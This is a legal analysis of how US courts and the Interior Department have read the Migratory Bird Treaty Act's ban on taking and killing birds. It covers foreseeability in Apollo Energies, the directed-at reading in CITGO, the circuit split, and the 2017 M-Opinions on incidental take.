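The court upheld Walker's second conviction. He argued that he had known only about the danger of exhaust pipes, and that this bird had died in the louvers. The Service replied that its letter had told him to secure every cavity. The court thought the wording of the letter did not matter, because someone who knows that birds crawl into one opening of a machine can foresee that they will crawl into another.

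### The constitutional argument

Both defendants argued that the Act was too vague to enforce. Tymkovich answered that the actions it criminalizes "may be legion, but they are not vague". He still limited the Act, for the following reason.

1. The misdemeanor requires no guilty state of mind.
2. A defendant commits it by bringing about a forbidden result, such as a bird's death, and the conduct that brings it about is often lawful and innocent in itself.
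3. Due process forbids the government to convict people who had no fair notice that their conduct could be criminal, or to convict them of something they did not cause.
4. Where innocent conduct becomes a crime only through its result, a person has fair notice, and causes the result in a legally meaningful sense, only if he could reasonably have foreseen it.
5. Therefore the government cannot convict anyone under the Act for a death that he could not reasonably have foreseen.

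The judges had to accept the first premise because it came from their own court's earlier decision about a dealer in eagle and owl feathers. When a statute threatens to punish a wide range of innocent conduct, the U.S. Supreme Court has usually read a mental element into it, as it did in cases about food stamps and machine guns. The Tenth Circuit could not do that here, which probably explains why it took the unusual step of limiting liability through causation.

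The fourth premise is the doubtful one. The Tenth Circuit relied for fair notice on *Lambert v. California* (1957) and on the U.S. Supreme Court's contrast between hand grenades and pencils. In *Lambert*, the Supreme Court threw out a woman's conviction for failing to register as a felon, because merely being in a city would not prompt anyone to ask about registration. Both sources concern whether a person could have expected a legal rule, but the Tenth Circuit required that the defendant could have expected the harm, and it stated in a footnote that his knowledge of the law was irrelevant.

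Kalyani Robbins, a law professor, disputes this step in *Paved with Good Intentions* (Robbins, 2012). She argues that an oil operator is nothing like Lambert, because he is not passive and, after decades of environmental law, can hardly be surprised that the government regulates oil production. In her view, due process requires only that he know he is in a regulated business, not that he foresee the particular way his equipment will kill.

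She is right that the court's precedents do not establish its conclusion, but there is a better argument for it. Suppose that in March 2007 Walker had known the Act by heart. He still would not have known to cap his exhaust pipes, because the Act does not mention pipes, oil or equipment of any kind. To learn that he was about to commit a crime, he also needed to know that birds could get into the pipes. An explosives dealer who knows that there are rules, by contrast, can find out what they require by reading them. So where a statute forbids a result without specifying the conduct, fair notice does seem to require some ability to foresee the result. Robbins can still reply that Walker should have looked inside his machines, and that reply has considerable force.

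### Whether this is negligence again

Robbins mainly objects that the court removed strict liability from the Act while claiming to keep it. Calling a death foreseeable means that the defendant should have foreseen it, and "should have known" is the test for negligence. In a footnote, the court itself says the relevant question is what knowledge the defendants "had or should have had" about birds dying in their heater-treaters. She argues that proximate cause is a narrower doctrine that excuses a defendant when a freakish later event causes the harm, and no such event came between Walker's open pipe and the bird that crawled into it.

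Her account of proximate cause is too narrow for this kind of offence. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code that Hamilton quotes, provides that where liability is absolute, the result must be "a probable consequence of the actor's conduct". This requirement applies whether or not another event intervenes, and it is stricter than the Tenth Circuit's test, since a death can be foreseeable without being probable.

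Robbins's larger charge is half right. Negligence ordinarily has two parts: the defendant should have foreseen the risk, and he failed to take reasonable care against it. The Tenth Circuit brought back only the part about foresight. Before the death that led to his second conviction, Walker had capped the pipes where agents found birds in the first search. A jury might well have thought this a reasonable response, but the court never considered whether it was. Once he knew that birds got into heater-treaters, he was liable for the next one, however sensibly he had tried to keep it out. Under the same reasoning, a utility that retrofits every pole and still kills the occasional eagle would be guilty. This standard is stricter than negligence but less strict than the one Robbins wants.

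Whether a death was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the risk. If the risk is "birds die in louvers", Walker could not have foreseen the second death. If it is "birds get into heater-treaters", he could. If it is "birds nest in holes", he could have foreseen even the first deaths, since everyone knows that. The court chose the middle description without explaining why, and a future defendant has no principled way to predict which one a judge will choose.

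Hamilton rejects a negligence standard because it would let companies escape liability whenever they could persuade a jury that a reasonable company would not have predicted the death. But she also wants to limit liability by requiring proximate cause, which includes foreseeability, so a company can still make much the same argument.

Robbins also reads the case as requiring the government to warn every potential offender in writing about each hazard before it can prosecute, which no agency could do. The court did not go that far. It dated Apollo's notice from the inspection of December 2005, before the Service had written to anyone. It also considered whether Walker had seen the news stories or belonged to the trade association, which would not have mattered if only a letter counted. The court rejected the magistrate's finding about industry knowledge for lack of evidence, but that evidence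 existed after the Service's campaign. An operator who left his pipes open in 2012 could not plausibly claim that nobody in Kansas had heard of the problem. The rule therefore protects operators from liability for the early deaths from a newly discovered hazard, and that protection shrinks as the news spreads. This harms birds, but much less than Robbins describes.

She also doubts that Walker would have acted on an earlier warning, since she says he "did nothing" to screen his equipment even after he received one. She is wrong that he did nothing, because the opinion records the metal caps.

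She proposes that the Interior and Justice Departments announce, by regulation or written policy, that they will prosecute only industrial, commercial and unusually hazardous activities, and then apply the purest form of strict liability to these. This would give better notice than the Act does now, and it would protect homeowners and most drivers. But the owner of an office tower is also engaged in commerce, and so was Rollins when he grew alfalfa. Both would lose the protection that foreseeability gives them, unless the departments wrote further exceptions.

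Mastic (2014), in *Over-Criminalizing the Migratory Bird Treaty Act*, criticises the same decision from the opposite position, as part of a trend towards broad liability in states with good conditions for wind power. A foreseeability requirement gives wind developers little protection, because they can usually predict before building that the turbines will kill some birds. A developer who commissions a careful survey of the site can predict those deaths in more detail.

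### The advantage of not looking

If a conviction requires actual knowledge of a hazard, operators can save money by not looking for it. Suppose an operator has 100 heater-treaters, birds have died in half of them, and a retrofit costs $125 each. If he opens them and finds the problem, he must either spend $12,500 or risk a conviction for every later death. He could avoid both the expense and the risk by never opening them. An operator deciding whether software should log its side effects would face the same choice.

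The phrase "should have known" is meant to close this gap, but it can mean two things. An operator may be at fault for failing to draw an obvious conclusion from what he has already seen or heard, or for failing to look. The Tenth Circuit applied only the first, weaker meaning to Walker's first conviction. It considered what he had been told and what the industry knew, but not whether he should have opened a heater-treater. If he had, he might well have found a bird, since agents had found remains in about half of the heater-treaters they inspected in the region. Industry knowledge is also a poor benchmark, because if nobody in the industry looks, nobody will learn of the deaths, and each operator can then point to the ignorance of the others.

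Judge MacBride had written in the California pesticide case that a defendant who deliberately avoids finding out can still be convicted. That covers an operator who suspects the truth and chooses not to check, but not one who has never thought about birds, which is surely the more common case.

Robbins's argument is strongest here. Ignorance is no defense under pure strict liability, so a company has a reason to search for hazards it does not yet suspect. She is right that the law can deter ignorance as well as carelessness. But strict liability also gives the company a reason not to look, because each carcass it finds and records is evidence of a crime it has already committed. Carcasses left uncollected can also disappear. In trials at Rangely, Lehman and colleagues found that scavengers removed 55.6 percent of hawk and owl carcasses, but only 6.8 percent of golden eagle carcasses. Even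 when they searched every month, they could not establish the cause of death for more than 40 percent of the birds they examined. A utility that does not search along its lines will leave prosecutors with much less evidence.

A better rule would treat operators as knowing whatever a reasonable inspection would have shown, and would protect them from prosecution for problems they report and then fix. Moon Lake's sentence imposed some of the first part after the fact, by requiring Moon Lake to hire a consultant on electrocutions and carry out a bird protection plan. The Service offered Kansas operators something close to the second part in 2006, when it held off recommending prosecutions and gave them until the end of the year to modify their equipment. But that arrangement depended on the Service's goodwill and on a tip. As far as the Service's witness at the trial knew, none of its officers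 had ever looked inside a heater-treater before then.

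## Logging, open oil tanks and the requirement of an act aimed at birds

The Tenth Circuit's foreseeability rule protects an operator who had no reason to expect that his equipment would kill birds. It could not have protected the oil company CITGO, whose staff had been seeing dead birds in two tanks at its Corpus Christi refinery since at least 1997. CITGO's lawyers argued that the Act did not apply because the company had not aimed any act at birds. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed. Its judges relied partly on two earlier decisions about logging, which were narrower than the judges made them sound.

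### Two lawsuits over timber

In *Seattle Audubon Society v. Evans* (1991), the plaintiffs tried to stop the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management from selling timber in areas that might be suitable for the northern spotted owl. They argued that logging the owls' habitat would amount to taking owls.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected the argument. As Tsang and Ward recount, its judges compared the MBTA with the later Endangered Species Act of 1973, which defines "take" to include "harm". That act's regulations define harm to include some destruction of habitat. Neither the MBTA nor its regulations mention harm or habitat. The judges concluded that "take" in the MBTA refers to the sort of physical conduct that hunters and poachers engage in.

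There are good reasons to treat habitat loss differently from direct killing. If geese die after eating poisoned alfalfa, an investigator can test the carcasses and identify the field. After loggers clear a forest, the owls move away and some of them starve or fail to breed over the next few years, but nobody can say which owl died because of which timber sale. Almost every farm, road and suburb also removes habitat, so a criminal ban on removing it would cover most uses of land.

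The Ninth Circuit did not say that only hunters can break the Act. It distinguished the FMC and California pesticide cases, saying that those decisions did not suggest that destroying habitat was a taking. *Take Two* (Graf, 2017), a law journal comment on the CITGO case, quotes the court's description of the poisonings as "direct, though unintended". If the judges had thought the Act covered only hunting, they would have had to say that those convictions were wrong.

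The second logging case, *Newton County Wildlife Association v. United States Forest Service*, came closer to direct killing. Loken (1997) wrote the opinion for the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from North Dakota to Arkansas. A local wildlife group and the Sierra Club wanted to halt four timber sales in the Ozark National Forest because the Forest Service had no permit under the Act to kill birds. The Forest Service conceded that logging would disrupt nesting birds and kill some. A nestling that dies when a logger fells its tree is killed about as directly as a hawk on a power pole, whereas a displaced owl might die of habitat loss.

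Loken nevertheless called such deaths indirect. He adopted the Ninth Circuit's phrase about hunters and poachers and applied it to "kill" as well as "take". He wrote that strict liability might suit hunters, but that making timber harvesting a crime would stretch the 1918 statute "far beyond the bounds of reason".

Loken also ruled against the plaintiffs for a separate reason. The Act's penalties apply to a "person, association, partnership, or corporation", and courts do not ordinarily count the federal government as a person. A week earlier, the Eleventh Circuit had rejected a similar lawsuit for that reason alone. In that case, the Sierra Club estimated that logging would kill between 2,000 and 9,000 birds. Loken called his conclusions about the Act's scope "necessarily tentative" because the Fish and Wildlife Service had not given the court its views.

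After the government won in Newton County, the plaintiffs asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. *Newton v. U.S*, the Justice Department's brief of January 1998 (Waxman, Schiffer and colleagues), defended only the ruling that the Act does not bind federal agencies. The department noted in a footnote that the hunting-only reading contradicted the government's position that the Act covered private loggers. The Supreme Court declined the case the next month, as Loken noted in a follow-up opinion, but such a refusal does not endorse the decision below. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act's prohibitions do bind federal agencies. Even if that is right, the result in Newton County does not depend on the hunting-only reading, because Loken also held that courts could not review the Fish and Wildlife Service's enforcement policy of not requiring the Forest Service to get a permit.

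### From timber to oil pits

In *United States v. Brigham Oil & Gas* (2012), a federal judge in North Dakota, which is in the Eighth Circuit, extended *Newton County* to the oil industry. Prosecutors had charged three companies over birds that died after contact with their reserve pits, which are open pits used in oil drilling. The judge dismissed the charges, holding that "take" means deliberate conduct and that using the pits was a legal and commercially useful activity outside the Act. He added that Congress could make such deaths a crime but should do so clearly.

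The demand for clarity is reasonable in a criminal case. The point about legality is weaker, because the Act doesn't exempt lawful business, and people can commit crimes while doing lawful work. A Louisiana judge had made a similar argument about legality in 2009, after brown pelicans died in an uncovered steel casing around one of Chevron's offshore wells. He stressed that prosecutors had cited no rule against leaving the casing open. By that reasoning, the result might be different for a company whose equipment was itself illegal, and a Texas judge had already convicted CITGO in 2007 over tanks that seemed to fit that description.

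### Tanks 116 and 117

Wastewater at the CITGO refinery went first through separators, which removed about 70 percent of the separable oil, and then into two roofless tanks that evened out the flow to later stages of treatment. Each tank was 30 feet tall and 240 feet across, with a surface of about an acre. In March 2002, Texas inspectors made a surprise visit and found 130,000 barrels of oil floating in the tanks, which stood along the ship channel next to waters on a major migration route.

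In *United States of America v. CITGO Petroleum Corporation* (2012), Judge John Rainey of the Southern District of Texas described what CITGO had known about bird deaths in its tanks. One employee had told his supervisor about dead ducks in the tanks and suggested roofs. Workers from the firm that cleaned the tanks testified that bird bones clogged their vacuum filters. An engineering manager had seen three dead pelicans at once. CITGO's environmental manager had suggested nets in the mid-1990s. After he saw a dead duck in 1998, he told senior management that any migratory bird killed in the tanks would violate the MBTA.

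The government charged CITGO with five counts of taking birds. Rainey heard those counts without a jury, convicted the company on three, and later fined it $45,000, or $15,000 per count. A jury had separately convicted CITGO of two Clean Air Act offences for running the tanks without emission controls, and the fine for those was $2 million. The appeals opinion lists the remains of 35 birds: 26 ducks, five white pelicans and four cormorants. Rainey wrote that the indictment alleged ten, all found in April and May 2003. Neither opinion explains the difference.

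Rainey refused CITGO's request to throw out the bird convictions. He adopted the Tenth Circuit's proximate cause test and found the deaths plainly foreseeable. CITGO had argued that his reading would also make criminals of people who drive cars or own cats. He answered that driving and owning cats are lawful, whereas the Clean Air Act required CITGO to cover its tanks. CITGO also had clear notice from a Texas regulation that told operators to net or cover large oily tanks and expressly warned that bird deaths could bring penalties under the MBTA.

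Writing for the Fifth Circuit, Jones (2015) reversed all the convictions in *United States of America v. CITGO Petroleum Corporation*. She held that the tanks were not "oil-water separators", the only equipment that the air pollution rule required CITGO to cover. That removed most of the basis for Rainey's answer about cars and cats. She rejected the answer in any case, because nothing in the MBTA makes a bird's death criminal because the defendant broke some other law. She was right, and the same point undermines the reasoning about legality in Brigham, since the Act doesn't excuse a death on the basis that the defendant's conduct was otherwise legal.

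Graf defends the convictions by arguing that Rainey really relied on foreseeability and that the illegality was irrelevant. But Rainey wrote that the illegality was what distinguished CITGO from a motorist. Without it, he would have needed another reason not to hold the motorist liable.

### What it means to take a bird

Jones held that a taking consists only of "deliberate acts done directly and intentionally to migratory birds". CITGO is the leading appellate decision for this directed-at reading.

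Prosecutors had accused CITGO of taking birds, not of killing them, so Jones confined her ruling to "take". Courts presume that Congress uses a legal term in its established sense unless there is some sign that it did not. Jones drew that sense from Justice Scalia's dissent in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home*, a 1995 case about the Endangered Species Act. Scalia wrote that to take a wild animal is to reduce it to human control by killing or capturing it. Jones reasoned that nobody does that by accident or by failing to act. The government pointed to the many meanings of "take" in a 1920 dictionary, but she answered that these did not matter if the word already had a settled meaning for wildlife.

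Graf objects that the CITGO opinion relied on Scalia's dissent in *Sweet Home* and on *Geer v. Connecticut*, an 1896 case about a state game law that predated any federal protection for birds. Neither objection is strong. By Graf's own quotation, the *Sweet Home* majority disagreed with Scalia because Congress had put its own definition in the Endangered Species Act, not because he had misdescribed the older usage. And an 1896 opinion is the right kind of evidence for what lawyers meant by a word in 1918. The definition also fits the facts, since it would be odd to say that CITGO brought a duck under its control by letting it drown.

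Graf's better objection is that the Act also says "capture" and "kill". If taking already means killing or capturing, Congress had no reason to list them separately. Some overlap is normal in a statute like this one, which forbids both "pursue" and "hunt" as separate acts. But Jones's definition makes the problem worse, because if "take" already covers every deliberate killing, "kill" adds something only if it covers killings that are not deliberate.

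Jones dealt with "kill" in a footnote. She noted that the Second Circuit had once wondered whether the word had any independent meaning in the Act, and that a related statute, the Migratory Bird Conservation Act, treats killing as a form of taking. Her best support is the Supreme Court's remark in Sweet Home that a similar list of verbs, including "kill", generally refers to deliberate actions. But in ordinary English, a driver who runs over a child has killed the child even if he didn't mean to. Jones said only that there was "reason to think" "kill" was also limited to deliberate actions, and did not decide the question. A prosecutor in Texas could therefore charge a refinery with killing ducks instead of taking them, though the footnote suggests that he would probably lose.

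The government also relied on the phrase "by any means or in any manner". Jones replied that these words describe how someone does a forbidden act and do not change which acts are forbidden. People hunt with bows and with shotguns, for example, and both are deliberate. Her reply is convincing for "hunt" and for "take" as she defined it. It is less convincing for "kill", because if killing a bird just means causing its death, leaving a tank of oil open beside a flyway is one manner of doing it. So this objection, too, depends on "kill", which the prosecutors left out of the charge.

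### The verbs Congress added later

Jones compared the MBTA with two wildlife statutes that Congress passed more than fifty years later. The Endangered Species Act defines "take" to include "harass" and "harm", and the Marine Mammal Protection Act defines it to include "harass". Regulations under both statutes extend these words to negligent acts. Jones concluded that Congress knew how to cover accidental harm when it wanted to. She added that in 1974, the year after the Endangered Species Act, Congress amended the MBTA to carry out a treaty with Japan without changing the word "take".

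This comparison works well for habitat, where the Ninth Circuit used it, but it is weaker for oil tanks. "Harass" and "harm" cover disturbance and injury as well as death, so Congress would have needed to add them even if "kill" already covered accidents. For example, even a broadly read ban on killing seals would not prohibit boats from scattering them.

The government argued that the Act covered industrial facilities because Congress had specified that the military exemption of 2002 did not extend to their operation. Jones wrote that this argument "makes no sense", because one narrow exception cannot expand a whole statute. Her reply is fair, but it also weakens her own point about 1974. The amendment that year added a treaty with Japan, and it gave Congress no more occasion to reconsider the meaning of "take" than the military exemption did.

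### An act without a guilty mind

Jones thought the Second and Tenth Circuits had confused the two elements of a crime. Strict liability removes the need to prove a guilty mind but not a voluntary act, so a court can't rely on it to find that an oil company took a bird.

Her examples show what the directed-at reading covers. A hunter who mistakes the species is still guilty, and so is someone who poisons a field to keep birds away and kills protected ones. She cited a 1990 Seventh Circuit decision upholding the conviction of a man who had spread poisoned grain to disperse birds on his property. But a driver who accidentally hits a bird has not taken it, and neither has the owner of a power line that a bird flies into. The reading therefore requires that the defendant was doing something to birds, but not that he wished to kill a protected bird, or perhaps even to kill at all.

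Jones's logical point is correct, but it doesn't settle the case. Strict liability is compatible with either reading of the verb, so the outcome still depends on which reading is right. CITGO committed the forbidden act if the verb means causing a death, but not if it means attempting to gain control of an animal.

Jones was also somewhat unfair to the judges she criticised. The Second Circuit did identify an act by FMC, and her only answer to its reasoning about duties to act was her definition of "take", which excludes omissions. In the Colorado power line case, Babcock had based his decision mainly on the verbs in the Act.

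Under the directed-at reading, a hunter who shoots a duck out of season commits a crime even if she honestly believes it is in season, but CITGO committed none, although its own manager had told his superiors that deaths in the tanks would be crimes. A company could be certain that pelicans would drown in its tanks next spring, decide that nets were too expensive, and still not "take" any birds, because it did not aim to kill them. Strict liability is usually justified as a way to make people who run dangerous operations more careful. The directed-at reading excuses those same people, which makes it hard to see what strict liability is for.

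A defender of Jones can reply that Congress passed a law about hunting, and that other laws should deal with oil tanks. Texas had such a law, but by Jones's own account nobody charged CITGO with breaking it.

### Windows, cars and cats

Finally, Jones argued that the government's reading would produce absurd results. She cited Fish and Wildlife Service estimates that between 97 million and 976 million birds die each year by flying into windows. Cars may kill about 60 million, and communication towers at least four or five million. In Wisconsin alone, cats were thought to kill 39 million. If the Act covers every foreseeable death, she wrote, the owners of all these things could be guilty, along with the owners of wind turbines, solar farms and church steeples.

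Babcock had argued that proximate cause would exclude such cases. Jones answered briefly that deaths at windows and towers are foreseeable too. They are, at least for a glass tower or a large fleet of vans.

But her answer works only against a test based on foreseeability alone. A court could also ask whether the defendant had left out some cheap and effective precaution. That test would clear most drivers and homeowners but convict CITGO, whose own staff had told it that it needed nets or roofs. Neither this test nor the phrase "aimed at birds" appears in the Act, so judges on both sides are supplying a limit that Congress did not write down. Jones's limit is easier to apply, but it lets off the worst offenders.

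Graf would rely more on prosecutors, who in practice have not charged people over cars, windows or cats. After US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of Canada geese and came down in the Hudson River, the Justice Department did not charge the captain. Graf concedes, though, that this approach gives prosecutors too much freedom and that their priorities may change with the administration, which largely defeats the argument for relying on them. Two Republican senators had already complained that the Obama administration was prosecuting oil companies while sparing wind farms.

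Jones's opinion is persuasive about the charge before her. The common-law meaning of "take" is a better guide than a dictionary, and it does not cover the death of a duck that lands in a tank by mistake. The opinion is much less persuasive as an account of the whole Act, because the hardest word for her reading is "kill", which she did not have to interpret.

### Whether three circuits really agree

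Jones counted the Eighth and Ninth Circuits as allies, which is why the split is usually described as three circuits against two. In 2020 a federal district judge in New York disputed this in a case about the Interior Department's 2017 opinion. According to the law firm Troutman, the judge read the logging decisions as holding only that destroying habitat is not a taking.

The Ninth Circuit distinguished the poisoning cases and has since avoided the larger question of whether the Act requires an act aimed at birds. In *Protect Our Communities Foundation v. Jewell* (2016), environmental groups sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting a company build a wind farm on public land. The court ruled for the agency because merely granting permission did not "directly or proximately cause" the taking of birds. It left open whether the company running the turbines would be taking birds, though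 a test based on proximate cause suggests that it could be.

The New York judge's reading fits the Eighth Circuit less well. Loken had before him a concession that logging would kill birds, not just drive them away, and he interpreted "kill" as well as "take". His words would cover an oil pit, and the judge in Brigham reasonably applied them to one. But Loken was ruling on a federal agency, had other grounds for his decision and called his own view tentative. The Eighth Circuit could therefore uphold a refinery's conviction without contradicting much that it has firmly decided. Of the three courts, only the Fifth Circuit has squarely held that an industrial operator who kills birds directly but unintentionally is outside the Act, and it held this only for "take".

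The Interior Department's appeal of the New York ruling might have led to a new decision from the Second Circuit, but the department withdrew it in February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The National Law Review's *The Pendulum Swings Back (Again) on Prohibition of Incidental Take* (2025) reported that the circuits still disagreed in April 2025.

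| Circuit | Main case | Threat to birds | What the court decided | Did it decide direct industrial killing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | FMC (1978) | Pesticide waste in a pond | The Act covers unintended deaths, and prosecutors and courts can use discretion in absurd cases | Yes: the Act covers it |
| Fifth | CITGO (2015) | Oil in open tanks | "Take" requires a deliberate act done to birds | Yes for "take"; it left "kill" open |
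| Eighth | Newton County (1997) | Logging in a national forest | "Take" and "kill" mean conduct like hunting and poaching; the Act appears not to bind federal agencies | Not firmly: the court called its view tentative |
| Ninth | Seattle Audubon (1991) | Loss of owl habitat | Destroying habitat is not a taking | No |
| Tenth | Apollo Energies (2010) | Oilfield equipment | The Act covers unintended deaths if the defendant could have foreseen them | Yes: the Act covers it |
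| Eleventh | Sierra Club v. Martin (1997) | Logging in national forests | The Act does not bind federal agencies | No |

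## The 2017 Interior opinion and the judgment that vacated it

The Fifth Circuit's CITGO ruling governed only three states. In January 2017, the Interior Department's lawyers concluded that its officers should not apply the directed-at reading nationwide. They reversed that position in December.

Both answers took the form of an M-Opinion, a formal legal opinion from the Solicitor, the department's chief lawyer. The Wildlife Management Institute's *New DOI Legal Opinion Changes Interpretation of Incidental Take* (2018) explains that these opinions set how the department applies the laws its agencies work under. An M-Opinion therefore binds the Fish and Wildlife Service, whose agents investigate bird deaths. It does not bind the courts or the Justice Department, which brings the prosecutions, but prosecutors depend on the Service for evidence and will rarely pursue a death that it has declined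 to investigate. A new Solicitor can withdraw an M-Opinion at any time. Mondaq's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act and the Sword of Damocles* warned that a later administration could easily reverse the December opinion. Later administrations withdrew it in 2021 and restored it in 2025.

### The January opinion

On 10 January 2017, ten days before President Obama left office, U.S. Department of the Interior Solicitor Hilary Tompkins issued M-37041, *Incidental Take Prohibited Under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act*. The opinion concluded that the Act prohibits incidental take, and much of it is a reply to CITGO.

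The reply depends mainly on "kill", which the Fifth Circuit had not needed to interpret. Tompkins argued that even if "take" has an old technical sense, no tradition confines "kill" to hunters. A 1915 dictionary defined it as depriving of life "in any manner and by any means", which is almost the phrase that Congress put at the start of the prohibition in 1936. CITGO's authorities show that bringing a wild animal under human control is a taking, but only Justice Scalia's dissent limits "take" to that meaning. This point is fair but limited, because people who use a word in a settled sense do not usually list the senses they are excluding.

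Tompkins also relied on the government's conduct. Conservation groups had repeatedly sued federal agencies over logging and other projects that killed birds, and the government never argued in its defense that the Act does not cover incidental deaths. The Service had also issued four special permits for such deaths. Three covered projects to rid islands of rats or foxes, and the fourth covered seabirds caught on the lines of the Hawaiian swordfish fishery. This record is good evidence that the government believed the Act covers incidental deaths, but not that this reading was correct.

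Tompkins distinguished incidental deaths from indirect ones. A duck that drowns in an oil tank dies incidentally but directly, so in her reading the Act covers it. Like the Ninth Circuit, she excluded indirect deaths from habitat loss. The Tenth Circuit had made foreseeability a condition of guilt, but Tompkins listed it among the factors officials could weigh when deciding whether to prosecute. This left her opinion very open to the objection that it gave prosecutors too much discretion.

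The new administration's Acting Secretary suspended M-37041 on 6 February, less than a month after its release.

### The December opinion

On 22 December 2017, Daniel Jorjani, the Principal Deputy Solicitor exercising the Solicitor's authority, signed M-37050, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act Does Not Prohibit Incidental Take* (2017). He concluded that the Act forbids only affirmative actions whose purpose is to take or kill migratory birds, their nests or their eggs. He accepted that the misdemeanor is a strict liability offence but, like the Fifth Circuit, treated that as separate from the question of which acts are forbidden. For example, a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a minor may be guilty without knowing the buyer's age, but only if he deliberately made the sale.

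The argument starts from five verbs in section 703: pursue, hunt, take, capture and kill. Courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. Citing a 1934 dictionary, Jorjani concluded that nobody can pursue, hunt or capture by accident. He argued that "take" and "kill", which can describe accidents, should also be limited to purposeful acts because they appear alongside those verbs. He denied that this made them redundant, because a person can hunt an animal without killing or taking it. That is true, but it shows only that "hunt" covers acts that "kill" does not. To show that "kill" was not redundant, he needed an example of a purposeful killing that the other four verbs would not cover, and he gave none.

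Like the Fifth Circuit, he read "by any means or in any manner" as describing how someone commits a forbidden act, not which acts are forbidden.

Much of M-37050 recounts the history behind the Act. By the end of the nineteenth century, commercial hunters had destroyed or nearly destroyed several species, including the passenger pigeon and the Carolina parakeet. By one estimate, the London market used the feathers of nearly 130,000 egrets in nine months. The Supreme Court had treated wild game as the property of the states, and when Congress gave the federal government power over the hunting of migratory birds in 1913, several courts struck the law down. The treaty with Britain was partly a way to get around this problem by giving Congress another source of power. Jorjani argued that a Congress unsure whether it could regulate even hunters is unlikely to have meant to regulate every business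 that kills birds by accident. He added that prosecutors did not use the Act that way until the 1970s.

This is good evidence of what worried Congress in 1918, but weaker evidence of what the current wording means, because Congress rewrote the prohibition in 1936. By then, sixteen years had passed since the Supreme Court upheld the Act and removed the constitutional doubt. Jorjani chose a 1934 dictionary because it was close in time to the 1936 wording, but he relied on the political context of 1918.

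The rest of his case is about how many people the broad reading would catch. He used the Service's estimates of the birds that die each year in the United States from causes connected with people:

| Cause | Estimated deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Cats | 2.4 billion |
| Building glass | 303.5 million |
| Vehicles | 200 million |
| Poisons | 72 million |
| Collisions with electrical lines | 25 million |
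| Communication towers | 6.5 million |
| Electrocution | 5.4 million |
| Oil pits | 750,000 |
| Wind turbines | 174,000 |

Prosecutors had brought cases over electrocutions, oil pits and wind turbines, which together account for about 0.2 percent of these deaths. Jorjani wrote that if the Act covers every killing, anyone who owns a cat, a car or a home is a potential criminal. Like the Fifth Circuit, he did not think a proximate cause requirement would protect them, and he added that a car that strikes a bird kills it as directly as anything could. His figure for vehicles is another reason to doubt Judge Babcock's assurance to motorists in the Colorado power line case.

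If nearly everyone is guilty, prosecutors decide who counts as a criminal. The Service had published voluntary guidelines for wind farms and promised to take compliance into account, but it also said it could not absolve a company that followed them. A wind company could therefore do everything the Service asked and still be committing a crime. Jorjani called this "the epitome of vague law", but he had written a few pages earlier that a ban on every killing would be a clear and understandable rule. The problem is less vagueness than that hardly anyone could obey such a rule, so officials could pick whom to charge. He cited complaints that they had gone after oil companies and spared wind developers.

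That objection is serious even if Jorjani's account of the verbs is wrong, but accepting it does not require accepting his conclusion. The Service could have answered most of it by issuing permits to companies that took reasonable precautions. In 2015 it had announced that it was considering regulations to allow such permits, but Jorjani correctly pointed out that it had never issued the regulations.

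### Baited fields and live-fire training

The two lawyers also disagreed about what Congress had revealed in later statutes. One of these, the Migratory Bird Treaty Reform Act of 1998, concerned hunters who shoot over bait, usually grain that someone has scattered to attract birds. In most circuits, these hunters had been guilty even if they had no way of knowing about the grain. Congress thought this unfair and limited the offence to people who know, or reasonably should know, about the bait. The Senate committee called strict liability "a hallmark of the law" and said it was leaving that standard in place for other misdemeanors.

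In 1998 Congress added a state-of-mind requirement for baiting. Tompkins argued that it would have had no reason to do so unless the Act otherwise had no such requirement. Jorjani replied that arguments of this type confuse the state of mind with the act, and here he was right. The 1998 law confirms strict liability, which Jorjani accepted. But shooting ducks over grain is aimed at birds on any reading of the Act, so the law doesn't help a court decide whether the Act covers birds that die accidentally in oil tanks.

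Neither lawyer drew any conclusion from another part of the same law, which raised the maximum fine for a misdemeanor from $500 to $15,000. The increase weakens an older argument for the broad reading, because the Second Circuit had given the small fines as one reason for allowing conviction without proof of intent in the FMC pesticide case.

The other statute is harder to reconcile with Jorjani's opinion. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Pirie* (2002), a federal judge in Washington held that live-fire military training violated the Act because it unintentionally killed migratory birds, and ordered the training to stop. Congress responded the same year in a defence bill that temporarily exempted the "incidental taking" of birds during military readiness activities, required the Defense Secretary to identify and reduce the harm, and directed the Service to write regulations authorising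 such deaths permanently. The Service did so in 2007. The exemption did not cover routine support work or the operation of industrial facilities. An appeals court vacated the *Pirie* ruling on other grounds in January 2003.

Tompkins argued that the exemption would have had no legal effect if the Act did not already prohibit incidental take, and that an enacted law deserves more weight than remarks in a committee report. Jorjani repeated the Fifth Circuit's reply that one narrow exemption cannot expand a whole statute, and added the Supreme Court's maxim that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". But Tompkins had expressly denied that the exemption expanded the Act, and in M-37041 had used the 2002 law as evidence of what the Act already meant.

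Jorjani's better reply, in the same passage, was that Congress was simply removing an obstacle to military training. That would be a good answer if the exemption were unconditional, but Congress told the armed forces to reduce accidental deaths and told the Service to authorise them, when it could have declared that the Act does not cover them. The Service would not need to authorise deaths that were already lawful. The exclusion of industrial facilities also suggests that somebody in Congress thought a fuel depot on a military base could violate the Act.

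These conditions make the 2002 law better evidence than an unconditional exemption would be, but only of what Congress assumed in 2002. The law is weak evidence of what "kill" meant to the people who wrote it into the Act in 1918. In 2009 a federal judge in New Mexico tried to avoid the problem by treating live-fire training as a direct taking, like hunting. That comparison is hard to accept because the troops were not firing at the birds.

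### Owls in a barn

On 11 April 2018 the Service's Principal Deputy Director sent staff a memorandum on how to apply M-37050. Staff could no longer use incidental take under the Act as a reason to withhold a permit or require a company to protect birds. Locke Lord's *USFWS Guidance Implementing Solicitor's M-Opinion Finally Grounds the Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (2018), a law firm's summary for clients, describes the guidance as going further than M-37050 in some cases.

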